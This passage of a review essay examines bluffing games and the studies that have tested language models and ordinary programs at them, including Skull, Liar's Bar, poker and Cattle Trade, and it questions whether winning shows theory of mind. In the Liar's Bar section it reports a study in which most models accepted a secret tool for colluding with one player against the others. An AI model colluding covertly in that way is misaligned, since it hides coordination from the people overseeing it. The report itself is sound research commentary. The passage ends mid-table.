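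| Jack raises with a rose | Jack raises with a skull | Chance that Jack has a rose | Morgan's chance with all three discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 86% | 64% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 56% |
| 30% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

Jack's habits in turn depend on what he expects the others to do, because raising with a skull makes sense only if he thinks somebody will outbid him.

Nina's move is also evidence about her disc. If she follows the 60% and 30% pattern, she passes 40% of the time with a rose and 70% of the time with a skull. A pass therefore lowers the chance that she has a rose to about 63%, so Morgan's chance of turning over all three discs falls to 54%, slightly below where it started.

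A 54% chance may still be worth taking, because after a pass Jack would have to turn over his own disc and one other. If he chose between Morgan's and Nina's at random, he would win the round about 70% of the time.

The 1/4 in these calculations assumes that players pick their discs at random. It stays the same for a player who has lost a disc at random, because each of the original four is still equally likely to be the one on the table. But under the rules on Board Game Arena, a player who turns over his own skull may choose which disc to lose. If he gives up a rose, the chance that his next disc is a skull rises to 1/3. If he gives up the skull, it drops to zero, but the other players don't know that he no longer has one.

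### What simulations of Skull reward

Two bachelor's theses from the University of Groningen simulated Skull with ordinary programs rather than language models, so they provide evidence only about which strategies work in the game.

In *Skull and Roses*, Ditu had two programs play 1,000 rounds against each other and repeated this 100 times. Both laid their discs at random and learned to bid by Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each bid in each situation and adjusts these values after wins and losses. A program that learned this way won an average of 734 of 1,000 rounds against one that bid at random.

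Ditu then forced one of the two learners to bluff. When its top disc was a skull, which happened in about a quarter of rounds, it made a bid of one 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 rounds, the bluffer won an average of 505.22 and its opponent won 494.78. Ditu's statistical test makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the gain is tiny. The bluffer bluffed in about 150 of the 1,000 rounds, so if the whole gain came from those rounds, bluffing raised its chance of winning each one by about 3.5 percentage points.

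The skull's position in the pile also mattered. When Ditu let the program bluff regardless of the order of its discs, it did worse the more it bluffed. An opponent who turns over even one of the bluffer's discs will hit a skull on top of the pile, but may not turn over enough discs to reach one underneath.

Ditu found no sign that the opponent learned to counter the bluffs, and suggests that it needed more rounds or a better learning method. But the opponent may not have needed to change its play. Suppose Jack and Morgan have one disc each, hers is a rose, and he bids one. Every round in this simulation has a winner, so a failed bid counts as a win for the other player. Morgan therefore wins by raising to two if Jack's disc is a rose, and by passing if it is a skull. She should raise unless he is more likely to have a skull than a rose. With discs laid at random, his disc is a skull only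 a quarter of the time, so raising is right even if he bluffs with every skull.

A player who chose his own discs could lay skulls more often. In this position, if he bid one whichever disc he had laid, he could lay a skull up to half the time before passing became Morgan's better option. Ditu's programs couldn't discover this because they didn't choose their discs.

Ditu treats bluffing as an example of theory of mind because a bluffer considers how an opponent will interpret a bid. But the program that benefited from bluffing didn't predict how opponents would interpret its bids. It bluffed at random in positions that Ditu had chosen in advance.

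Ditu also forbade one or both learners to bluff. This made no difference to the results, so Ditu concluded that the learners rarely bluffed when allowed to. But the simplified code in the thesis takes the higher of the learner's chosen bid and its highest safe bid, which would never prevent a bluff. If the full program does the same, the comparison can't show how often the learners bluffed.

### Keeping a record of bluffs

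Oortman Gerlings, in *The game of skull testing strategies against random play*, tested whether it helps to remember who has bluffed. Six programs played 1,000 games in each setting, again with randomly chosen discs. Compared with the standard program, some were more likely to raise in general, some were more likely to raise after laying a skull, and some were both. A tracking program recorded each opponent's past bluffs and became less likely to outbid players who had bluffed.

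The tracker won more games than the standard program in only one of eight settings. It was also much more passive, with totals ranging from 1,236 to 1,633 highest bids in 1,000 games, while the standard program made 1,942. Against five opponents that bluffed with skulls, 57% of the tracker's winning bids succeeded, compared with 68% for the standard program.

This is weak evidence against modeling opponents, because the tracker's estimate was poor. As printed, the formula divides a player's bluffs by his failed bids and ignores his successful ones. If Jack made nine successful bids and then failed one by turning over his own skull, the formula would estimate his bluffing rate at 100%, and the tracker would never outbid him again.

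Even an accurate estimate might have helped little when the tracker could use it only to pass. Passing works well against a player who has laid a skull, because he then has to turn it over himself. But his loss helps all five of his opponents, and the player who passed doesn't score a point.

The simulation itself also has problems. The printed formula for the standard program makes a raise more likely as the bid gets harder to fulfill. If all six players had one disc down, a player with a rose would raise to two 20% of the time and to six every time. The actual chance of success would be 75% for a bid of two and about 24% for a bid of six.

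The scores are inconsistent as well. Oortman Gerlings reports that one standard program won 152 of 1,000 games and scored 1,330 points. A game ends when a player reaches two points, so the program could have scored at most 1,152 points, with two in each game it won and one in each of the other 848.

Oortman Gerlings concludes that bluffing improves a player's chances and that a low level of theory of mind may work best in Skull. Neither conclusion is secure. The detailed results are for the tracker, so they show only indirectly how well bluffing worked. Because the tracker tallies past bluffs, its results test one simple opponent model, not reasoning about what opponents believe.

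### Language models at Skull

Only one published study appears to have had language models play Skull. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) tested ten models on 22 different games. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and seven smaller open models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each model played 56 four-player games of Skull with no talking, and the first successful bid won the game.

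Each model played 56 games of Skull, which is too few to rank the models at Skull alone. A player of average strength would be expected to win 25% of them, with a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, so a model would need about 21 wins to be two standard errors above average.

The ratings may make the models look even closer together than they are. He et al. compare each pair of players in a game, and the player with the higher score wins the comparison. If the three losers in a four-player game of Skull finish with the same score, three of the six comparisons are ties.

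He and colleagues also give a combined Elo rating for four bluffing games: Skull, Liar's Dice, Coup and Sheriff of Nottingham. GPT-5 mini came first with 1,082, followed by GPT-4o with 1,055 and Gemma 3 4B with 1,019. Gemma 3 27B, which has nearly seven times as many parameters as Gemma 3 4B, came last with 954. The uncertainty ranges of the two Gemma ratings don't overlap, so the larger model was probably worse at these games overall.

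The overall differences were modest. Under the Elo formula, GPT-5 mini should outscore the lowest-rated model in about 68% of comparisons. In the study's hidden-role games, such as Werewolf, the best model should outscore the worst in about 84% of comparisons.

The combined rating is a poor guide to Skull, partly because it includes Sheriff of Nottingham, which rewards something different. There, merchants try to smuggle goods past a sheriff, who can inspect a bag or accept a bribe to let it through. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model and the weakest overall, came first in this game. As sheriff, it inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, and 85% of such bags contained contraband. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o inspected far fewer and often accepted the bribe, even though the smuggler gained more from the deal than they did. A sheriff who always inspected bribed bags would do well without working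 out what each merchant was thinking.

He and colleagues examine these bribes in detail, but their main analysis of the models' behavior doesn't cover bids in Skull. The most useful figures would be how often each model bids after laying a skull, how often another player then outbids it, and whose disc the model turns over after its own.

### The rules of Liar's Bar

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) describes a version of Liar's Bar for four language models. Each player starts with five cards, and each round has a target rank of King, Queen or Ace. On their turn, players put down one to three cards and claim that all of them are of that rank. Jokers match any target.

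Only the next player may challenge. If any of the cards doesn't match, the player who put them down must pull the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers. If they all match, the challenger must. The chance of being shot is 1/6 on a player's first pull and 1/5 on the second, rising to certainty on the sixth. The last surviving player wins.

Zeng and Rudzicz reduce luck by giving every player two target cards, one Joker and two cards that don't match. A player can therefore put down three cards honestly, but must make at least one false declaration to get rid of all five.

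The scoring affects how willing a player should be to challenge. Catching a bluff earns two points, and so does letting an honest play pass. Challenging an honest play costs one point if the challenger survives. If p is the chance that the play is a bluff, and we ignore the revolver, challenging and letting the play pass are equally good when

2p − (1 − p) = 2(1 − p)

which gives p = 3/5. A player should therefore let the play pass even if it is slightly more likely than not to be a bluff. Somebody who saw only the number of challenges might mistake this for gullibility. The revolver complicates the choice, because a wrong challenge can eliminate the challenger and a right one can eliminate the bluffer.

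The limit on who may challenge also makes bluff success rates hard to compare across games. If each opponent independently had a 20% chance of challenging a bluff, it would succeed 80% of the time in Liar's Bar but only 33% of the time in six-player Coup, where any of five opponents can challenge. A model's success rate in Liar's Bar also depends heavily on who sits next to it.

### Styles of play and the effect of talk

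*Social Behaviour and Strategic Adaptation of LLMs in Multiplayer Sequential Games*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, found that open models played a text version of Liar's Bar in distinct styles without being told to. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, changed their strategies when their prompts included the full history of play and they could talk to each other. These changes significantly altered the scores, and talk was the main cause.

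This is evidence that the models adapted, but not necessarily that they got better at bluffing or at judging bluffs. A player needs a complete history to work out how often an opponent lies. If talk had more effect than the history did, the models may have responded mainly to what the other players told them, which doesn't require estimating anyone's hidden cards.

Talk also allows players to cooperate. Zeng and Rudzicz found that most of the models they tested would accept a secret tool for working with one player against the others. An ally in the next seat can let every bluff go unchallenged, so a player's bluffs may succeed even if nobody believes them.

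## Poker and Cattle Trade: bluffing with bets and offers

A poker player bluffs by betting as if their cards were good, without making any claim about them, and an opponent has to match the bet to see them. Most poker experiments with language models use Texas hold'em. Each player gets two hidden cards, and five shared cards appear face up in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one, and they can fold, call or raise. A player wins at once if everybody else folds. Otherwise, the remaining players show their cards and the best hand wins.

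### Prompting GPT-4 to consider beliefs

In *Suspicion-Agent*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to get a language model to bluff by reasoning about beliefs. They gave GPT-4 the rules of a game and a series of prompts, but did not train it on the game.

The main test game was Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker with two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player gets one card, and one shared card appears after the first round of betting. A player whose card matches the shared card wins; otherwise, the higher card wins.

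Before each game, GPT-4 reviewed all its earlier games against the same opponent. It then chose a move in one of three ways. In the plain version, it proposed several plans and estimated how likely each was to win, without considering how the opponent played with different cards. In the first-order version, it also described the opponent's habits with each card, estimated which card the opponent held, and predicted how the opponent would respond to each plan. In the second-order version, it also had to consider what the opponent, who could see only GPT-4's moves, would believe about GPT-4's habits.

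In one published example of second-order play, GPT-4 had a Jack, the lowest card, and the opponent had just called. GPT-4 wrote that if it raised, the opponent might be 80% sure that it had a King. It estimated a 70% chance that the opponent had a Jack, predicted that the opponent would usually fold a Jack to a raise, and calculated that raising would gain 0.36 chips on average.

The plan depends on a second-order belief, but GPT-4 made a mistake with the probabilities. It had estimated that this opponent calls 70% of the time with a Jack, 40% with a Queen and 20% with a King. It then used the 70% as the chance that he had a Jack, given that he had called. Since GPT-4 had one of the two Jacks itself, only one of the five cards it couldn't see was a Jack. Bayes' rule gives

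P(Jack, given the call) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 37%

GPT-4's estimates imply that the opponent would then fold to a raise about 46% of the time. If he won whenever he didn't fold, raising would lose 0.2 chips on average. Raising might still have been the best move, because GPT-4 estimated that folding would lose two chips.

### How well Suspicion-Agent played

Guo and colleagues had the second-order version play 100 games against each of four programs trained on Leduc hold'em. It won 142 chips from NFSP, 45 from DQN and 24 from DMC, and lost 22 to CFR+. The first three had learned by trial and error, while CFR+ used a form of counterfactual regret minimization to approximate an equilibrium.

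A player could win or lose between 1 and 14 chips in a single game. If the typical amount was four, the standard error of each total is about 40 chips. The 142 chips won from NFSP would then be hard to attribute to luck, but the other three results are too close to zero to interpret.

NFSP had an obvious weakness, because it called every bet. CFR+ won only 21 chips from it, as expected of a program that ignores its opponents' mistakes. The matches against NFSP are the best evidence that Suspicion-Agent profited from an opponent's habits. They are also why Suspicion-Agent had a higher average than CFR+, which Guo and colleagues present as one of their main results.

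The comparison between the three versions provides weaker evidence. Against DMC, the plain version lost 72 chips, the first-order version lost 26, and the second-order version won 24. The 50-chip gap between the first-order and second-order versions is less than the standard error of the difference, about 57 chips. Against CFR+, the plain version lost 89 chips and the second-order version lost 22. Results improved with more reasoning about beliefs, but the second-order version also raised the most, so it may have gained from being more aggressive, regardless of its beliefs about the opponent.

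Guo and colleagues later ran the same prompts on Phi-3 Medium, a small open model from Microsoft. It did better than GPT-4 against three of the four programs and worse against the fourth, NFSP, which makes it harder to credit GPT-4 with a special ability.

After every game, Suspicion-Agent's record included the card the opponent had held, even if the opponent had folded. In ordinary poker, a player who folds doesn't have to show his cards. Without the opponent's cards in the record, Suspicion-Agent's result against CFR+ fell from −22 to −42 chips, but its result against DMC rose from 24 to 51, so the effect is unclear.

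They also tried the system on two-player Coup and a version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, but report only selected examples from those games.

### Poker players that keep notes

Suspicion-Agent's prompts asked for beliefs about the opponent, so the experiment couldn't show whether a language model would form such beliefs unprompted. Lin and Hou addressed this question in April 2026. They had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of Texas hold'em against each other. Each player started with 10,000 chips.

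The researchers varied whether players could keep notes and whether they received advice on poker strategy. They ran five sessions for each of the four combinations, or 20 in all. Some players could write notes in a file between hands and read them later, while the others were told not to create or open any files. One session ended after 86 hands because a player had eliminated both opponents.

Lin and Hou scored the notes on a scale from 0 to 5. A note with nothing about a particular opponent scored 0, a frequency such as "folds 30%" scored 1, and a label such as "aggressive player" scored 2. A conditional prediction, such as what a check on the fourth shared card would mean, scored 3. A plan based on a prediction scored 4. A note about the opponent's view of the writer, roughly a second-order belief, scored 5.

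They also counted simple bluffs, which ignore the opponent, separately from bluffs that a player made because its model of the opponent predicted a fold. The table shows the share of hands with at least one bluff of each kind.

| Notes | Poker advice | Highest score for notes (average) | Hands with simple bluffs | Hands with bluffs based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3.0 | 25.0% | 18.2% |
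| Yes | No | 2.8 | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 0 | 14.0% | 0% |
| No | No | 0 | 19.8% | 0% |

Players with notes typically wrote labels within the first seven hands and predictions by about the fifteenth. Poker advice made little difference to the scores, though players with the advice made more bluffs based on an opponent model. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behavior resembling theory of mind.

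The scores in the table don't fit the rest of the study. Lin and Hou write that individual players with notes and advice often reached level 5 and averaged 3.3, which is impossible if the highest score in every session was 3. They may have calculated the session scores differently, but they don't explain how.

### Why players without notes scored zero

The stark contrast between the conditions follows largely from the method. Lin and Hou scored beliefs by reading the notes, so they had nothing to score for players who weren't allowed to keep notes. A player without notes could have thought "Jack always folds to a big bet" on every hand and still received a 0.

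The same problem affects the bluffs. A researcher has to know what the player predicted to count a bluff as based on an opponent model, and Lin and Hou describe no source for these predictions other than the notes. If there was no other source, they would have counted any bluff based on an opponent model as a simple bluff when the player had no notes.

Lin and Hou argue that players without notes had equivalent information in their context window (the text available to the model) but formed no opponent models. They would need to have examined those players' reasoning to know this. Asking every player the same question during play, such as how likely Jack was to fold, would have allowed a fair comparison.

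The claim that nobody prompted the players to think about opponents is also doubtful. According to the study's methods, players without poker advice were told to play poker "and track opponents". The invitation to keep notes may have encouraged them further. Lin and Hou acknowledge the problem with the notes and suggest testing players who must reflect on their opponents but can't save what they write.

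Claude Sonnet 4 originally scored the notes, and GPT-4o gave the same score to 79.5% of a sample of 127. This agreement makes the scores more trustworthy as a description of the text, but it doesn't show that the predictions in the notes affected any moves.

### Did the notes affect play?

The notes seem to have changed players' moves rather than only giving them something to quote. Lin and Hou have better evidence here, because they measured how often players followed a simple chart of which starting hands to raise and which to fold. Among players with poker advice, those with notes followed the chart 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without notes. Every session with notes had a lower figure than every session without.

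This doesn't show that beliefs about opponents caused the change, because the notes could also have contained lessons about the player's own strategy. Lin and Hou tested the link more directly by comparing how a player played against an opponent before and after first labeling that opponent. Across 43 such cases, the player's play shifted about twice as much as that of memoryless players did at arbitrary points in a session.

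The comparison may be unfair because many labels appeared within the first few hands. If a player writes "Jack is aggressive" after hand six, its play before the label is averaged over only six hands, and that average will often differ from the later one by chance. Memoryless players whose sessions were divided nearer the middle would have shown smaller shifts even if nobody was adapting. The difference was also not statistically significant in one of the tests.

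The notes were not very accurate either. Lin and Hou checked 56 labels against the opponents' actual play, and 55.4% were right about whether an opponent did more or less of something than the others, when guessing would be right about half the time. But players wrote more emphatic labels about opponents whose play was further from the average, so they seem to have noticed which opponents were unusual, even though they couldn't reliably tell in what way.

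Part of the difficulty is that all three players were copies of the same model, so they may have had few stable differences to notice. Games against different models, or against programs with known habits, would test accuracy better.

Swapping the names in the file would be a stronger test of whether players use their notes. If Jack folds easily and Nina doesn't, a player that uses its notes should start bluffing Nina and stop bluffing Jack after the swap. If it only quotes the notes, its bluffs shouldn't change.

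### Did memory improve results?

Lin and Hou's design can't show whether notes help a player win. Either all three players at a table had notes or none did, so any player's winnings came from opponents with the same advantage. Measuring the benefit would require seating a player with notes against players without them.

The study instead reports the gap between the richest and poorest players at the end. With poker advice, the gap averaged 45,246 chips when players had notes and 22,535 when they didn't. Luck could explain that difference, and even a real one would show only that results were more uneven.

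The figure is also strange because the three players started with 30,000 chips in total. The gap could exceed that only if more chips entered the game, and Lin and Hou don't mention players buying more.

Lin and Hou describe players with notes as departing from optimal play to exploit opponents. But the chart was a conservative guide for larger tables, and they note that good players enter many more hands when only three people are playing. Departing from the chart could therefore have been an improvement or a mistake, whatever the reason.

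### The poker tournaments

Unlike Lin and Hou's experiment, a tournament can show which models win. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (December 2025) reported results for 17 models that had played 20,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player can bet all their chips at any time. The models played at tables of ten. Each game lasted 100 hands, and players who lost all their chips were out.

Vals AI ranked the models with TrueSkill, a rating system for games with more than two players. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first with a rating of 1,132, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash came third. A reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, had a rating of 1,090 and cost far less to run than GPT-5.2. Poker results depend partly on luck, so the order is uncertain. GPT-5.1 finished seven places below the older GPT-5, and Vals AI saw the same model's final chip count vary widely when only the cards changed.

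GPT-5.2 played many hands with steady aggression, while Gemini 3 Flash played few hands and bet less often. Llama 4 Maverick, which did poorly, also played many hands but rarely bet or raised, and it often folded after putting chips in.

These figures are poor measures of bluffing. Vals AI measured how often each model bet or raised after the first shared cards appeared, but that includes bets on strong hands. It also measured how often each model won when players showed their cards. A successful bluff doesn't count toward this second figure because the hand ends before anyone shows, while a called bluff usually counts as a loss, so a model could improve its score by bluffing less.

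Kaggle Game Arena, a platform for matches between AI models, held a poker tournament from February 2 to 4, 2026. The top eight models played one-on-one no-limit hold'em in a knockout, according to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026). The announcement came out on the first day, so it doesn't give the final standings. It also has no figures on bluffing.

A knockout tournament ranks poker players poorly because one unlucky match can eliminate the best player. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes the knockout at Game Arena's first event, in chess, as an exhibition, with the official ranking based on more than a hundred matches between every pair of models.

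In a separate five-day tournament, o3 beat eight other models. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes the win to consistent play and reports that most of the models struggled with bluffing, position and basic math.

### Against a near-equilibrium program

A language model that wins a tournament against other models may be a weak player. In Ferguson and Ferguson's betting game, for example, the player who always bluffs would finish first in a tournament against opponents who always fold, but would win nothing from an opponent who always calls.

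Researchers need a strong, fixed opponent to measure a model's strength separately from the weaknesses of other models. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had 14 language-model setups each play 5,000 hands of one-on-one no-limit hold'em against a program that approximates an equilibrium. It corrected the results for luck with a method that reaches the same precision with about a tenth as many hands.

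All 14 lost. The table shows some of the results in big blinds, the larger of poker's two compulsory bets, per 100 hands.

| Player | Result per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (highest reasoning setting) | −16 ± 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20 ± 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −31 ± 5 |
| Grok 4 | −60 ± 15 |
| Program that always folds | −65 ± 3 |
| GPT-4o | −65 ± 15 |
| GPT-4 | −136 ± 26 |
| Program that plays at random | −285 ± 30 |

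For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Without Suspicion-Agent's prompts, GPT-4 lost twice as much as a program that folded whenever it could. By early 2026, the newest models had closed most of that gap, but even the best still fell well short of equilibrium play.

Some of the losses came from misread cards rather than from opponents' play. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. Such a mistake could affect every later decision in the hand.

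GPT-5.3 was also easy to read. When it faced a raise before the shared cards appeared, it reraised only with its best hands and called with almost all the others it played. An opponent who noticed this could fold to its reraise unless they also had an excellent hand. Provost and colleagues found that models tended to choose the best move for the hand they held, without accounting for the other hands they could have held in the same position.

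The benchmark doesn't fully penalize this fault. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but an opponent who notices the habit can win every round by playing paper. Provost and colleagues distinguish moves that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy from reasonable moves that a player makes too often or too rarely. Their program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it measures only the first kind of mistake. Against an opponent that did adapt, GPT-5.3 could lose more than 16 big blinds per 100 hands.

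The test also does not measure how well a model learns about particular players, which is the skill that notes are meant to support. A near-equilibrium opponent has few habits to exploit, so a model with this skill would gain little by using it.

### Hidden offers in Cattle Trade

Poker players hide their cards and bet openly, whereas Cattle Trade players can see everyone's cards but not all of the offers. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts the game from Kuhhandel, a 1985 card game also known as *You're Bluffing!* Players collect sets of four matching animals, ranging in value from 10 points for chickens to 1,000 for horses. A player's final score is the total value of their complete sets multiplied by the number of those sets.

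On each turn, a player either auctions the top animal in the deck or challenges an opponent for a kind of animal they both have. In an auction, the seller can take the highest bidder's money, or pay the bidder that amount and keep the animal.

Players bluff during challenges. The challenger puts money cards face down, and the opponent sees the number of cards but not their value. Some money cards are worth 0, so three cards may be worth a lot or nothing. The opponent can accept the money unseen and hand over an animal, or make a hidden counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the players exchange the money they offered, and whoever offered more takes the animal from the other. If both players have at least two of that animal, two are traded instead of one.

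Suppose Jack challenges Morgan for a pig with three face-down cards. If she accepts and the cards are all 0s, she loses a pig for nothing. If she counters with a 10, she beats the bluff and takes Jack's pig. If Jack's offer is worth more than 10, she loses her pig but still gets his money, so the counteroffer has cost her only 10 coins compared with accepting. If a pig is worth 100 coins to her, beating the bluff is worth 200, because she keeps her own pig and gains his. The counteroffer breaks even when

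200p = 10

where p is the chance that Jack is bluffing. This gives p = 1/20, or 5%. If Morgan has a 0 card, she can counter with that and risk nothing. A real offer still pays her in full, while a bluff leads to a tie and new offers.

A player with a spare low card therefore rarely has good reason to accept. Morgan can work this out from the rules, without any particular insight into Jack.

### Simple programs against language models

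Müller and Müller ran 242 four-player games with seven inexpensive language models and three ordinary programs. In 60 games, all the players were language models. In another 168, one language model played against three programs. They later added Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the remaining 14 games.

Each program followed its own strategy. TrackerAgent tracked all the animals and estimated how much money each opponent had. SetRaceAgent tried to complete sets as quickly as possible. EconomyAgent limited its spending and bluffed only when it estimated that an opponent was unlikely to counter.

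The table covers 98 of the games. The rating is based on finishing order and has a margin of error of about 3 points for most players and 5 for Sonnet. A bluff is an offer containing only zero-value cards.

| Player | Rating | Offers that were bluffs | Challenges accepted | Bids against oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 8.8% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| TrackerAgent | 28.7 | 27.0% | 0.0% | 58.7% |
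| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 7.0% | 32.1% | 6.8% |
| SetRaceAgent | 27.3 | 23.0% | 34.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 15.7% | 44.3% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.9 | 17.0% | 45.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 15.2% | 28.6% | 74.6% |
| EconomyAgent | 22.1 | 30.6% | 14.8% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 15.6% | 26.4% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 25.7% | 51.1% | 78.5% |

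TrackerAgent finished above six of the seven language models, and SetRaceAgent finished above five. Gemini 3 Flash finished first, winning 72.9% of its games. Its rating is too close to TrackerAgent's to tell which is better, but it won 19 of the 28 games in which it was the only language model, while a player only as strong as its opponents would have won about seven. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 14 of 28 such games, and none of the other four models that played 28 won more than four.

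Frequent bluffing wasn't associated with winning. The two best language models bluffed least, but TrackerAgent did well while bluffing about three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. The bluffing rates count only offers worth nothing, so they exclude cases where a player adds two 0 cards to a 10 to make a small offer look larger.

Some offers that do count may not deceive anyone. Müller and Müller praise Gemini 3 Flash for offering 0 to bankrupt opponents and large sums to rich ones. But an opponent with no money can at best tie an offer of 0, and after three ties the challenger wins. The offer works even if the opponent knows what it is worth. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted its offers to its opponents' resources, which is useful but doesn't require predicting what they believe.

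TrackerAgent does the same thing more precisely. It infers opponents' hidden wealth from public events and bids just above what it estimates an opponent can afford. It never accepted a challenge, which fits the calculation for Morgan. Its strength shows that a player can do well in this game by tracking hidden information accurately.

Müller and Müller write that no language model matched this tracking even though each received the same information. But TrackerAgent remembered the whole game, which lasts 50 to 60 turns, while a language model saw only about ten recent events and its own notes, which could hold about 300 tokens. If it hadn't noted earlier that Jack received 500 coins, it might have had no way to find that out later. The study didn't vary the size of the notes, so it can't show how much the limited memory mattered.

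All seven models also ran on a low reasoning setting. The results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026, or even to the same models on a higher setting.

### Bidding against oneself

The last column of the table counts bids that a player made when nobody else had bid since its previous one. In one auction, DeepSeek V3.2 raised its own bid from 10 to 850 coins over 49 rounds while everyone else passed. This looks like a failure to track that it was already winning, even though the auction prompt identified the current highest bidder.

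Müller and Müller don't treat every such bid as a mistake. All the bidders choose at the same time, and the auction continues until everybody passes in the same round, so a player who expects a rival to bid again might raise first. The three programs, including the two that did well, also bid against themselves in 59% to 67% of cases. A low rate didn't guarantee success among the language models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 9% but finished near the bottom.

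Bidding more than one can pay is a clearer error. The programs and Gemini 3 Flash never did it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did it most often, in 1.2% of its auctions. As a penalty, the player must show everyone how much money he has. This is especially harmful in a bluffing game because his opponents then know exactly how much they need to offer to beat him.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also spent all its money and then challenged an opponent for a goose. Any opponent with a 10 could beat its offer. Müller and Müller's measure counts offers made up only of 0 cards as bluffs, even if the player has nothing else to offer, so this model may have made some of its apparent bluffs only because it had no money left.

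## Whether good play shows that a model tracks other players' beliefs

TrackerAgent, the program that finished above six of seven language models in Cattle Trade, kept count of the other players' animals and money. It attributed no beliefs to anyone. Its success is awkward for anyone who wants to argue that a model has theory of mind because it wins bluffing games. That argument has two premises:

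1. The model plays better than luck can explain.
2. Nobody could play that well in that game, against those opponents, without working out what they believe.

Good play shows that a model works out what its opponents believe if luck does not explain the results and the play required an understanding of beliefs. A long enough series of games can settle the first condition. The second is much harder to show, because a player can do well in several ways that don't involve understanding beliefs.

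### Other ways to play well

A player can win by counting cards, following an equilibrium strategy or facing weak opponents, without considering anyone's beliefs. In Liar's Dice, for example, a program that only looked up an equilibrium strategy won about two thirds of its games. An estimate of the opponent's style made little measurable difference to a language model's results.

Familiarity with a game is harder to rule out. Random deals don't help, because a good strategy works for every deal, and language models' training data includes a lot of advice on poker and some on Coup. Kuhn published his solution in 1950, so a model could bluff with a third of its 1s because it has read that figure. Researchers could test for this by changing the rules. When the bet in Kuhn's game is more than twice the ante, neither player bluffs at equilibrium, so a model that kept bluffing with a third of its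 1s would probably be repeating the published answer. A model that stopped might have calculated the new answer, but that still wouldn't show that it had considered anyone's beliefs.

A player can even predict a particular opponent without considering her beliefs. Suppose Morgan has folded to eight of Jack's last ten raises. Jack can expect another fold because the pattern is likely to continue, or because he thinks Morgan believes he raises only with strong cards. Either reason would lead him to make the same bluff. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) similarly notes that research on strategic play has mostly examined whether models reason strategically, without isolating how they do it.

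The two explanations make different predictions when Morgan's beliefs change before her behavior does. If she has just caught Jack bluffing for the first time, her record still predicts a fold, but a player who considered what she now believes about Jack would expect a call.

### Different depths, same move

Researchers often describe reasoning about other players in levels. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) explains these levels using a standard example, a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Players who pick at random average 50. A player who expects random picks should choose 33, one who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22, and one who expects 22 should choose 15. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to the equilibrium, 0. People most often choose numbers around 33 or 22.

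Each level in this game has its own number, though a model that picks 0 may simply remember the textbook answer. Bluffing games have fewer moves, so different levels can lead to the same one. In Kuhn's game, for example:

- An honest Jack passes when he has the 1.
- If Morgan expects honesty, she folds the 2 to a bet.
- If Jack expects her to fold, he bets with the 1.
- If Morgan expects that bluff, she calls with the 2.
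- If Jack expects her to call, he passes with the 1.

Of the players on this list who hold a Jack, the most calculating passes and so does the most naive, so a pass doesn't show how far ahead a player has thought.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem with specially built games, including one for five players in a ring, where each depth of reasoning up to ten calls for a different move. In one condition, models saw only samples of the other players' moves. The models that reasoned more deeply also wrote more about what other players thought, and answers that included such reasoning were more often correct. This is better evidence than a win rate, although better general reasoning might explain both results.

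*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that a model keeps the same level of reasoning throughout a repeated game. Such a model would keep bluffing after an opponent had started to call.

### Predicting a player and acting on the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish two abilities that most tests do not separate: literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to what they do.

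They had several open models from 2023 play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who made the same move every time. A separate prompt asked each model to predict the opponent's next move. The researchers measured functional theory of mind by regret, which is how much less a player earned than the best possible response would have:

regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) / number of rounds

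A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player choosing at random would average 0, while one who always countered the opponent's move would average 1, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. The table also shows what each player's regret would have been if it had acted on its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had acted on them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
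| Program that counts past moves | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
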